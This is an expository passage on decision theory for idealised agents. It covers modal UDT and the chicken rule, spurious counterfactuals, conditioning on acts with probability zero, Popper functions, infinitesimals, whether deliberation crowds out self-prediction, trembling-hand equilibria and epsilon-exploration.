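Theorists later restated these agents in provability logic, which keeps the box for "is provable" and the ordinary connectives and drops the rest of arithmetic. This makes it possible to calculate what an agent does without examining any code. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, gives a very small example (cousin_it is Slepnev's username). The agent is a sentence A, the outcome is a sentence O, and the aim is for O to be true. The agent's rule is

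A ↔ □(A → O),

so A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O. If O is the same sentence as A, the implication is trivial, and both are true. If O is "not A", then A turns out to be equivalent to "PA proves a contradiction". That is false if PA is consistent, so O is true again.

Agents with more acts and outcomes follow the same pattern. Modal UDT, named for the modal logic of provability, goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the acts in a fixed order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default act.

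There is no separate chicken rule here, and cousin_it commented that he could no longer remember why the older versions had needed one. The order of the search makes it unnecessary. If PA proved that the agent would not take some act, it would also prove that the act led to the best outcome, which would give the agent grounds to take it. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that since the agent can't take an act it provably does not take, it must have found another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA does not rule out any of its acts and all the proofs it finds are genuine.

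The first possibility occurs, for example, when modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and considers the ten before the five. It immediately proves that taking the ten yields 10, the best outcome, and stops. PA can prove that this happens, so it proves that the agent does not take the five, and hence also that taking the five would have yielded 10. Fallenstein pointed out this case in a comment on cousin_it's post. Another reader concluded that an agent needs to avoid only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals.

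### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran proved that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome in a large class of problems, the provably extensional ones. In these problems, PA proves that any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome. The environment may run the agent and respond to its act, but not to how the agent chose that act or to what anyone can prove about the agent.

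The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent could when it searches for proofs from PA together with φ. The sentence φ can be the full list of which act leads to which outcome. With that list among its axioms, the agent can prove that the best act leads to the best outcome. Its search can't stop earlier at a better outcome, because its axioms are true and no better outcome is available.

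This comes close to writing the answer into the agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version that is harder to dismiss. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that can be stated in provability logic, provided modal UDT's axioms prove which act the rival takes and what outcome it gets. Since the outcome depends only on the act, modal UDT can then prove that the same act would bring it the same outcome. It takes that act unless it has already found one at least as good. According to a comment on the post, the extra axiom can be the statement that PA is consistent, or a stronger statement of the same kind for harder problems, so it does not have to mention the decision problem. The comment adds that the result should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

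Suppose act 1 leads to the good outcome if PA is consistent, and act 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in PA alone cannot prove that act 1 leads to the good outcome, and may take act 2. If the agent also assumes PA is consistent, it takes act 1.

The theorem lets the designer choose the axioms after seeing the problem, and no fixed set of axioms works for every problem. For any particular agent, one can define an environment that computes what that agent does and punishes any agent that does the same. This environment is extensional because the outcome depends only on the act. The original agent is always punished, while a very simple program that takes the other act gets the reward. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can solve this problem, but that version fails in another environment built the same way.

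### Judging acts that an agent did not take

The optimality theorem compares what modal UDT gets with what a different agent would have got in its place. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that we would rather know whether modal UDT itself would have done better with a different act. The group deliberately chose the easier comparison between agents, then proved the theorem within two days, during a visit by Easwaran.

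The post also distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. An agent considers first-person counterfactuals while deciding what to do, and an observer uses third-person counterfactuals to judge whether some agent should have acted differently. The chicken rule protects only first-person counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. An observer who uses proof-based UDT to find the best act for this program may pick Med. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. The program has no rule that would make it return Med in response to the proof, so nothing blocks the vacuous conditional.

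*Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a stricter definition. An act leads to an outcome if PA proves that the act implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent won't take the act. The definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA proves that the agent won't take the act, there are not enough counterfactuals, as with High and Med in the example. If PA proves neither that the agent won't take the act nor which outcome would follow, the counterfactuals are ambiguous. In both cases the observer knows that something is wrong, whereas the simpler method recommends Med without warning.

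When every act leads to some outcome in this sense, the post calls the agent and its environment "fully informative". Modal UDT then always takes the act that leads to the best outcome. The post calls this result "rather trivial", and it is useful only to the extent that the definition of "leads to" is right. Fallenstein found a case in which the definition gives a clear answer that looks wrong.

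### Where the imagined act takes place

The case depends on what the agent is considering when it evaluates an act it will not take. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, and also of larger structures, called non-standard models, that contain the ordinary numbers plus extra elements greater than all of them. A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models. In such a model, one of the extra elements satisfies PA's definition of a code for a proof that 0 = 1, although no ordinary number does.

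If PA does not disprove that the agent takes an act, the agent takes it in some model of PA. So the chicken rule supplies the situations whose absence causes vacuous truth, but they are peculiar. The agent's program is the same in every model, so it takes a different act only because different sentences count as provable there. In general, it takes the act in exactly those models where "PA proves that the agent does not take this act" is true and the chicken rule, explicit or implicit, applies.

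Fallenstein's problem makes the payoff depend on this peculiarity. Act 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Act 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take act 1, in which case it leads to the worst. A program that simply takes act 1 gets the best outcome, because PA has no proof of the falsehood that it doesn't. Modal UDT takes act 2. The proof goes as follows:

1. PA proves that act 2 leads to the middling outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. Modal UDT therefore takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 leads to the best or the middling outcome.
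2. Suppose PA also proves that act 1 leads to the worst outcome. If the agent takes act 1, PA has then proved two different outcomes for act 1, and so proves that the agent does not take it. By the rules of the problem, act 1 leads to the worst outcome.
3. So if PA proves "act 1 leads to the worst outcome", that sentence is true. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence.
4. If the agent did take act 1, it would get the worst outcome, which happens only if PA proves that it does not take act 1. PA would then be unsound. So the agent takes act 2.

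The agent takes act 1 only in models of PA that contain a "proof" that it doesn't, and act 1 is a disaster in all of those models. The sentence that leads the agent to reject act 1 is not vacuous in the old sense, because PA does not prove that the agent won't take act 1. The sentence therefore meets the stricter definition, under which the problem counts as fully informative and act 2 as the best choice.

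The optimality theorem still holds, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on the act. Every agent fails in some environment that punishes that particular agent whichever act it takes, but here it seems that the agent could have had the best outcome by taking act 1. The proof applies only to agents that reason in PA, though Fallenstein notes that one can build a similar problem for a stronger system. The Troll Bridge problem uses a related construction against the chicken rule itself.

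### When another program predicts the agent

Unlike Fallenstein's environment, predictors are not contrived, and they can also respond to what is provable about an agent. For example, two environments might offer the same two acts, left and right. The outcome is good in the first if PA proves that the agent goes left, and in the second if PA proves that the agent goes right. A program that always goes left succeeds in the first, and one that always goes right succeeds in the second, but no decision theory expressible in provability logic succeeds in both.

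The reason again lies in the models in which PA is inconsistent. An agent of this kind learns about its environment only by checking what is provable. In those models everything counts as provable, so the agent gets the same answers in both environments and does the same thing in both. To succeed in both, it would have to provably go left in one and provably go right in the other. PA would then prove that the agent acts differently in the two environments, which is false in those models. PA would therefore rule them out and prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

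Even the order in which an agent checks its acts under the chicken rule can matter. Two identical copies of Slepnev's halting-oracle agent cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The result changes if the first agent looks for proofs about its own defection first and the second looks for proofs about its own cooperation first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, each agent takes the act it checks first, so the first agent defects and gets 5. The only utility that PA could prove for the first agent's defection is therefore 5. If PA proved this, the first agent would defect, and the proof would be correct only if the second agent cooperated. But the second agent can prove nothing better than 0 for cooperating, so it won't cooperate. PA therefore proves no utility for the first agent's defection, step 2 fails, and the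 first agent breaks down. Neither agent uses the rule in ordinary play, so a programmer would have had no reason to think that the order mattered.

### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen complains that the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", since it has its complete source code and an oracle for provability but acts so that it can't predict itself. A commenter on Slepnev's post found the construction less interesting on reflection, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse would have much the same effect. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a "hack", which removes one contradiction but leaves open what a counterfactual is. Fallenstein's problem illustrates this, because the agent avoids the contradiction but still has a poor idea of what act 1 would lead to. However, Benson-Tilsen regards the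 search-order theorem as "some small evidence" that agents able to prove everything provable must accept some handicap of this kind.

He also doubts whether an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. If PA is sound, the rule is never triggered, so it looks like dead code, which programmers normally delete. Deleting it would make the spurious proofs possible again. The agent can't prove in PA that the rule is never triggered, since that would again amount to proving PA's consistency, but this doesn't show that the agent would see a reason to keep the rule.

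The closest results are in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which studies when an updateless agent would want to modify itself. Its agents use probabilities instead of proofs. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world where utility depends only on outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same outward behaviour. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits, and then act as if it had. Both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

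That does not resolve the doubt about the chicken rule, because an agent without a strict preference for a change may still be indifferent to it, and could delete the rule for no reason. Demski and colleagues also assume that the agent does not already know the details of its own policy, but the chicken rule is meant to ensure this ignorance. In another of their theorems, the agent knows that its actions come from its decision procedure but need not know which ones, much as Slepnev's agent knows its code but can't prove what it will output.

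An agent that reasons with probabilities must still be uncertain about what it will do, because it cannot condition on an act it is certain it will not take. Benson-Tilsen notes that the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule, immediately taking any act with probability zero, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

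## Acts with probability zero

Suppose an agent follows evidential decision theory perfectly and knows that it does. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and the ten has the higher expected utility. The agent is therefore certain that it will take the ten, and it assigns probability zero to taking the five. Calculating the expected utility of the five then requires dividing 0 by 0, which leaves it undefined. But the agent's only reason for rejecting the five was its lower expected utility, and the agent can't make that comparison once it is certain of its choice.

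The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explicitly restricts the evidential formula to acts with a credence (subjective probability, or a person's degree of belief) above zero. But Easwaran points out in *Conditional Probabilities* that decision theory needs probabilities conditional on each of the agent's possible acts.

In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) first thought it didn't matter much that an act with probability zero has no defined expected utility, because people make mistakes and so always have some chance of choosing the worse act. He then considered a choice between a donut and a year of torture. Someone quite imperfect might still have no chance of choosing the torture. In that case the torture has no defined expected utility, and it is unclear what makes the donut the rational choice. Pruss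 is undecided about how much weight this objection carries.

Pruss's other argument is stronger. Good's theorem is usually taken to mean that, under certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational agent can expect to do at least as well with more information as with less. This is false of imperfect agents, since a nervous driver, for example, may be safer not knowing how steep the drop beside the road is. Applying the theorem therefore requires making sense of an agent that is certain to maximise expected utility, but the acts such an agent rejects have no expected utility. Pruss doesn't question the mathematics. He thinks one could probably extend the theorem to imperfect agents that come ever closer to perfection, but he would prefer not to have to.

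In Pruss's cases the agent chooses well and lacks only a justification, but an undefined conditional probability can also lead to a bad choice. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent that knows its own source code and whose model of the world assigns probability 1 to its taking the five. Conditioning on taking the ten then gives "complete garbage". Depending on how the agent handles the garbage, it may always take the five, which makes its model accurate. A repair therefore has to give the ten a value of 10. Replacing 0/0 with an arbitrary number isn't enough, because if that number is 3, the agent still takes the five.

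### Conditional probability without the ratio

One can avoid the division by zero by denying that conditional probability is a ratio. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that people had the concept long before they had the formula, and that the formula captures it badly. Suppose a point is chosen at random on the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere, with equal areas equally likely. The probability that the point lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, seems to be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is zero, and the ratio is undefined.

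Hájek also has simpler examples. Anything possible should have probability 1 given itself. Someone who has learned that a die landed odd gives "even" a probability of zero, but the probability of "even" given "even" is still 1. Sometimes there is no unconditional probability to divide by. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2 even if we have no idea who Joe is or whether he ever tosses coins.

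Hájek therefore takes conditional probability as basic, and defines the unconditional probability of A as its probability given something that is necessarily true. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had already written axioms for this approach. A Popper function assigns a probability to A given B directly, and its most important axiom is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

If C is a necessary truth, the axiom reduces to P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, dividing by it gives the usual ratio. When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(A | B) is, so the axiom allows P(A | B) to have a value but doesn't determine it.

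For the two bills, suppose the agent is certain that it will take the five and get 5. Let r be the probability that the ten pays 10, given that the agent takes it, and suppose that it otherwise pays nothing. The expected utility of the ten is then 10r. Any r from 0 to 1 satisfies Popper's axioms, and changing r does not change any unconditional probability. If r is 1, the agent values the ten correctly and takes it, which it was certain it would not do. If r is 0.2, it values the ten at 2 and takes the five. So if the agent correctly predicts that it will take the five, r is at most 1/2, and the agent values the ten at no more than 5 instead of 10.

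Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, proves that any two Popper functions P and Q defined on the same events can be combined into a single Popper function, which uses P for conditions to which P gives positive probability and Q for conditions to which P gives zero. He calls the result a "frankenfunction". An agent's ordinary probabilities, however well supported, therefore do not restrict its opinions about acts that it is certain not to take.

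Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, argues that even conditional probabilities that seem obvious, as with the equator, depend on assumptions about symmetry that people make without noticing. He asks how probable it is that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. Half of the circle's length is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71% of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator than to a pole, every point lies on some such circle, and no circle seems special, which suggests 0.71. One can get 1/2 by requiring that the conditional probabilities stay the same when the sphere rotates, but the uniform distribution over the surface does not imply this requirement.

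Easwaran denies that every pair of events has a single conditional probability. Andrey Kolmogorov, who wrote the standard axioms of probability, also devised a method for conditions of probability zero. His method treats the condition as one possible result of an experiment, and the answer can depend on the experiment. If the experiment identifies which circle through the poles contains the point, the answer to Myrvold's question is 0.71. If it measures the point's distance from the plane of the Greenwich circle, the answer is 1/2.

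An agent's options do form a list of possible results, since it will take exactly one of them. But Kolmogorov's method still does not determine a value for the ten. The method requires the conditional probabilities to average out to the unconditional ones. This restricts the values for the circles, because together the circles cover the whole sphere. A single rejected act has no weight in the average, so any value for it satisfies the requirement. Hájek similarly concedes that another method, which takes the limit of ever narrower strips around the equator, gives no answer in finite cases such as the die.

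His example of Joe's coin is more useful here. We know the probability of heads given a toss from what we know about the coin, without needing an opinion about Joe. Likewise, an agent that knows what each bill is worth can judge directly that taking the ten yields 10. Popper's axioms allow this judgement, unlike the ratio formula. But the axioms don't supply the judgement, and a wrong one would satisfy them equally well.

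Popper functions help when an act has probability zero but is still possible in the agent's model. If the model treats the act as logically impossible, conditioning on the act means conditioning on a contradiction, and a Popper function then assigns probability 1 to everything, which is the probabilistic version of explosion.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another repair keeps the ratio but replaces the zero with an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Mathematicians have consistent systems that contain such numbers. If the point has an infinitesimal probability ε of lying on the equator, it has a probability of ε/2 of lying on the equator's western half, and the ratio is 1/2.

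In the case of the bills, this means the agent takes the five with probability 1 − ε. It takes the ten and gets 10 with probability rε, and takes the ten and gets nothing with probability (1 − r)ε. The probability that it gets 10, given that it takes the ten, is therefore rε divided by ε, or r. The infinitesimal cancels, and r is as unrestricted as before. The agent now has a well-defined expected utility for taking the ten, but that value is correct only if someone chose the right r.

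Hájek also objects that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable", because nobody can say which infinitesimal they mean. In one standard construction, each infinitesimal is a class of infinite sequences of ordinary numbers, and two sequences belong to the same class if they agree "almost everywhere". To make this precise, one must decide for every set of positions in the sequence whether it counts as almost all of them or almost none. The odd-numbered positions, for example, must count as one or the other. The proof that a complete set of such decisions exists does not provide one. Later writers have disputed that this makes infinitesimals impossible to specify. The dispute hardly matters for the two bills, since ε cancels.

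A more relevant objection is to regularity, the principle that usually motivates infinitesimals. Regularity allows probability zero only for impossibilities, and Hájek points out that this conflicts with ordinary learning. When you learn for certain that a die landed odd, you give "even" a probability of zero, although it could have landed even. Regularity would also make an omniscient being irrational, since it is certain which possible world is actual. An agent that reads its own source code and works out what it will do is in a similar position. Under regularity, it cannot be certain of what it has learned unless it counts every other act as impossible.

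If utilities have finite upper and lower limits, an agent with only an infinitesimal chance of error loses at most an infinitesimal amount of expected utility. That makes it close enough to Pruss's perfectly rational agent for most uses of Good's theorem. A small but non-infinitesimal chance of error lowers expected utility by more than an infinitesimal amount.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its choice

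Some philosophers think an act should never get probability zero, because people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. The usual slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, separates two versions. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

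Under the weak thesis, the ratio would stay defined, and an option's value would follow from the agent's other probabilities. If taking the ten has no probability, the ratio has no denominator, so an evidential decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis must treat conditional probability as basic. Hájek drew this conclusion in 2003. The theorist therefore needs something like Popper's axioms, which allow any value for the ten.

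*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the strong thesis and a different version of the weak one. Levi's weak thesis requires only that each option be a "serious possibility", meaning compatible with everything the agent fully believes. A serious possibility can have probability zero. For example, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of fair tosses could fail to settle at one half, though this has probability zero. Levi's weak thesis therefore does not by itself prevent a division by zero.

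Levi's argument for the strong thesis is about betting. Suppose a diner can have red or white wine and prefers the red. Someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses the red. She can pay up to £10 for the bet, choose the red and lose nothing, so her fair price is £10. If her credence equals the rate at which she would bet, she is certain that she will choose the red. The white is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is not one of her options. Only the red is left, which her principles of choice recommend anyway. The principles have nothing to rule out and are, in Levi's phrase, "vacuously applicable". Levi does not call this incoherent, but he gives up the probabilities because he thinks that principles of rational choice should sometimes exclude something.

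Rabinowicz objected that a person might be willing to take the bet together with the red wine but unwilling to take the bet alone, because she doubts that she will go through with the red. Levi replied that such a person lacks control over her choice. He argued that if taking both really is an option for her, she can be sure of carrying it out.

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn gave a related argument, based on how bets on one's own acts differ from other bets. Suppose one bet costs £1 and pays £11 if you stand on one leg, and another costs £100 and pays £110. The odds are very different, but you gain £10 either way, so you should be equally willing to accept either bet and stand on one leg. Your willingness therefore does not reveal any probability that you would have stood on one leg. Spohn also argued that such probabilities are useless, because a decision depends on what each act would lead to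 and how much the agent likes the results, not on the probability of the act itself.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects all of these arguments. He denies that credences are betting rates, because a bet can change the probability of the event it is about. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if someone had promised him a million dollars for doing so. Spohn claims that probabilities of acts are useless, but Hájek points out that evidential decision theory, as its founder Richard Jeffrey stated it, uses them as denominators in its formula.

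Hájek also thinks the strong thesis has strange consequences. A diner still considering the wine list can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and far more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. The thesis also rules out some credences about things other than the agent's own acts. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about going to Iraq, he may not have one about her worrying either.

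Liu and Price answer the objection about gaps by arguing that familiar cases contain similar gaps. They also reject the assumption, which underlies much of Hájek's argument, that an agent should know more about her own state of mind than an observer does.

Hájek's reply to Levi bears most directly on the division by zero. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. While it works this out, the inferior options remain possible. An ideal reasoner would see the answer immediately without deliberating, so in that case rationality crowds out deliberation. In Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, which Hájek cites, the agent starts with a probability for each option and calculates the expected utilities. It then raises the probability of the options that do better than its current mixture of options, and repeats this until one option has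 a probability of virtually 1.

An evidential agent of this kind can start with positive probabilities for both the five and the ten and compare them before it becomes certain. This is a reasonable answer to the donut case if there was some moment, however short, when the torture was not yet ruled out. But the value it calculates is only as good as its starting beliefs. The method also fails for an agent that is certain from the start that it will take the five, and Pruss's perfectly rational agent may never have been uncertain either.

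Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek overlooks why people find the thesis attractive. She borrows Berislav Marušić's example of someone who is considering running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will probably give up the training, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. If she believes she will keep it up, she ignores her evidence. Vavova compares her with a runner who will certainly train but has a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners should see their chances differently, because keeping up the training, unlike winning the lottery, is up to the runner.

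Her conclusion is weaker than the strong thesis. People may have credences about their own choices, and these can be useful. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange for support. But during deliberation, such credences should not play the role they would play for an observer. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws a similar distinction. In its example, neuroscientists have implanted a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts, and they tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts the walk. A decision would also give him a view of his future, but that view would rest on his reasons for acting instead of on evidence about what is likely.

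If this is right, an agent that is certain it will take the five still has to decide whether to do so, and should not treat its prediction as a reason to ignore the ten. That seems correct, but an evidential agent still doesn't know what to put into its formula. The formula divides by the probability of taking the ten, which is still zero, and Vavova doesn't offer another number to use.

### How causal decision theory avoids the division

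Causal decision theory does not divide by the probability of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study. The value of studying depends on the probability that she passes if she studies. Evidential decision theorists interpret this as a conditional probability, while causal theorists use something closer to the probability of the sentence "if she were to study, she would pass". This sentence can be probable even when she is certain that she won't study.

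Newcomb's problem shows how evidential and causal decision theory differ on acts with probability zero. Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake, and an agent is certain that it will take both boxes. In evidential decision theory, the value of taking only the closed box is undefined because that act has probability zero. If the act had any positive probability, its value would be $1,000,000. A causal agent that is certain to take both boxes is certain that the closed box is empty, so it values taking only the closed box at $0 and taking both at $1,000. If it were certain to take only the closed box, the values would be $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

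In this example, the causal agent's values do depend on how probable it thinks its own acts are, because those probabilities affect its beliefs about what is in the box. Hájek uses cases of this kind to argue that causal decision theory also needs probabilities for options. But the causal agent only multiplies by these probabilities, so its values are still defined when one of them is zero.

In the five-and-ten problem, a causal agent that is certain it will take the five can still value the ten at 10, and so take it, but only if it already believes that taking the ten would get it 10. Instead of using conditional probabilities, causal decision theory assumes that there are facts about what each act would cause, even acts that will never happen, and that the agent has sensible beliefs about those facts. This is easy to accept for a student who could study but won't, though it is harder for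 a program that knows its own code, because supposing that it takes the ten means supposing that a fixed calculation has a different result. A designer can avoid the question by treating the act as an input from outside the model, like a button that Alexei presses in his video game. The agent then values the ten correctly if the designer wrote the right payoff into the model, but takes the five if the designer wrote 3 instead.

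## Giving every act a small probability

The most common repair gives every act a probability above zero, so that the agent never divides by zero when it calculates the value of taking the ten. If the agent actually performs each act occasionally, it also gathers evidence about the act's results.

Some theorists assume that every act has a positive probability. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes this assumption, so the predictor in its version of Newcomb's problem must make mistakes with some small probability ε. For an evidential agent, taking only the closed box is then worth 1,000,000 × (1 − ε), and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × ε. If ε is 0.01, these values are 990,000 and 11,000, and they approach 1,000,000 and 1,000 as ε shrinks. Any small ε gives the same ranking here, but in other problems the result depends on where the small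 probability comes from.

### From proofs to random choices

A designer can also build the assumption into the agent. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes four rules for doing so.

| The agent takes an act if | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|
| it proves that it will not take the act | if its axioms are sound, they do not rule out the act |
| the act has probability zero | every act has a defined expected utility |
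| the act has a probability below ε | the agent keeps taking every act, so it has experience of each |
| a random device selects the act, with probability ε | the same, using randomness from outside the agent |

The top row is the chicken rule. The rule for probability zero is equivalent to the chicken rule if the agent gives probability zero to exactly what it can disprove. Raising the threshold from zero to ε addresses a different weakness. An agent has little experience of acts it almost never takes, so its estimates for them are likely to be poor even when they are defined.

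The bottom row is epsilon-exploration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Demski considers it very similar to the rule above it, because an agent's predictions about itself can replace the random device. Scott Garrabrant explains how in a 2020 talk, *What would I do*. A program predicts the probability that it will output "left". If the probability is below 1/2, it outputs "left", and otherwise it outputs "right". If it output "left" too often, a good predictor would raise the probability above 1/2, and the program would output "right". In the long run it outputs "left" about half the time, in a pattern the predictor cannot anticipate. With ε in place of 1/2, it outputs "left" with frequency ε.

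### The threat that nobody tests

Game theorists faced a similar problem decades earlier. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market with only one seller, the incumbent. If the firm enters, the incumbent can accommodate it or start a price war.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | −5 | −5 |
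| The entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates | 5 | 5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. "Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "stay out, fight". If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant prefers 0 to −5. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 10 whatever it plans, so it has no reason to change its plan. Because the entrant never enters, the statement "whenever the entrant comes in, the incumbent chooses its best response" is vacuously true, even though fighting would be a bad response to entry.

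Now suppose an entrant that intends to stay out comes in by mistake with probability δ. The incumbent's expected payoff is 10 − 15δ if it plans to fight and 10 − 5δ if it plans to accommodate. With δ at 0.01, these are 9.85 and 9.95. Accommodating is better for every positive δ, so "stay out, fight" is no longer an equilibrium. Once the incumbent plans to accommodate, the entrant does better by coming in.

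Reinhard Selten based a definition on this idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games where every player makes every possible move with at least some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. Selten's simpler test from 1965 requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, a part of the game that can stand as a game of its own. This test rules out the threat to fight here. But it can miss a bad plan when a player has to move without knowing exactly what has happened so far, and Selten conceded that his earlier use of "perfect" was "premature".

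### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Trembles do not always determine what a player should believe after an unexpected move. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, describes an entry game in which the entrant is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only the entrant knows which. The incumbent gets 50 if it accommodates. If it fights, it gets 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one.

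Suppose that both kinds of entrant plan to stay out, but one comes in. To find the probability that it is weak, the incumbent would use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. But the formula divides by the probability of entry, which is zero. If entrants sometimes come in by mistake, the answer is defined, but it depends on which kind makes more mistakes:

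- If weak and strong entrants are equally careless, the entrant is weak with probability 0.5. Fighting is worth 30, so the incumbent accommodates.
- If weak entrants make nine times as many mistakes, the entrant is weak with probability 0.9. Fighting is worth 54, so the incumbent fights, and both kinds of entrant have good reason to stay out.

The incumbent fights whenever weak entrants make more than five times as many mistakes as strong ones. It doesn't matter whether mistakes happen once in a hundred games or once in a billion, because the overall rate cancels, as the infinitesimal did with the two bills. Rasmusen writes that the nine-to-one belief is compatible with Bayes' rule but has no justification.

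*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made such beliefs part of the definition of an equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal for the rest of the game given the player's beliefs about what has happened, even at points that the players never reach. The beliefs at those points must be limits of those Bayes' rule gives when every move has positive probability. The nine-to-one belief meets this condition because weak entrants can be assumed to make mistakes with probability 9δ and strong ones with probability δ, with δ then shrinking to zero.

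Later work questioned how reasonable these beliefs are. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that each of them fits some single hypothesis about how the players have been playing, but Kreps and Ramey showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) that some do not. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2023), Milchtaich objects that sequential equilibrium forces "a single, arbitrary belief system" on the players and proposes a version that does not.

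Another of Rasmusen's examples shows that two reasonable beliefs about an unexpected act can lead to opposite decisions. A university knows that 90% of people hate economics. Admitting someone to its PhD programme is worth 20 to both sides if the applicant loves economics and −10 to both if not, and a rejected applicant loses 1. Suppose everyone expects to be rejected, and so has no reason to apply, but one application arrives. If it is a mistake that anyone could have made, the applicant probably hates economics. Admission is then worth −7 to the university on average, so it rejects the applicant. But someone who hates economics would lose by applying whether admitted or rejected, so the university could instead infer that the applicant loves economics and should be admitted.

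Rasmusen suggests avoiding the question by assuming that a few people who love economics also enjoy filling in forms, and so always apply. The university then receives real applications and doesn't need a theory of mistakes. Exploration is meant to give an agent similar evidence about acts it would otherwise never take.

### When only a fault leads to the better act

An act can also have a defined but misleading value when the agent takes it only by accident. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a worse act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. For the two bills, suppose that the agent takes the ten only after a strike, that strikes occur once in a billion choices, and that the damage costs 8. The value of the ten, conditional on taking it, is then 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than 5, so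 the agent takes the five.

The agent's probabilities are all correct, since it does end up with 2 whenever it takes the ten. But an undamaged agent that took the ten would get 10. Making strikes rarer doesn't help, because their probability cancels when the agent conditions on taking the ten. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined values are only part of the problem. A conditional probability also includes information about what would cause the agent to take the act, which may be irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

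Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of an agent that always goes left because it believes it would go right only if damaged. They add that people make strange predictions about acts they will not take. Someone who imagines taking the five might think, "I'd have to be blind!" This is harmless because it counts against the worse bill, whereas the agent in the cosmic-ray case has the same kind of thought about the better bill.

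Deliberate exploration can correct the agent's estimate. Let q be the fraction of the times the agent takes the ten that follow a strike. The ten is then worth 10 − 8q, so the agent prefers it when q is below 5/8. If the agent also takes the ten at random once in a thousand choices, q is about one in a million, and the agent values the ten at about 9.99999. The random choices correct the estimate because, unlike the strikes, they do no damage.

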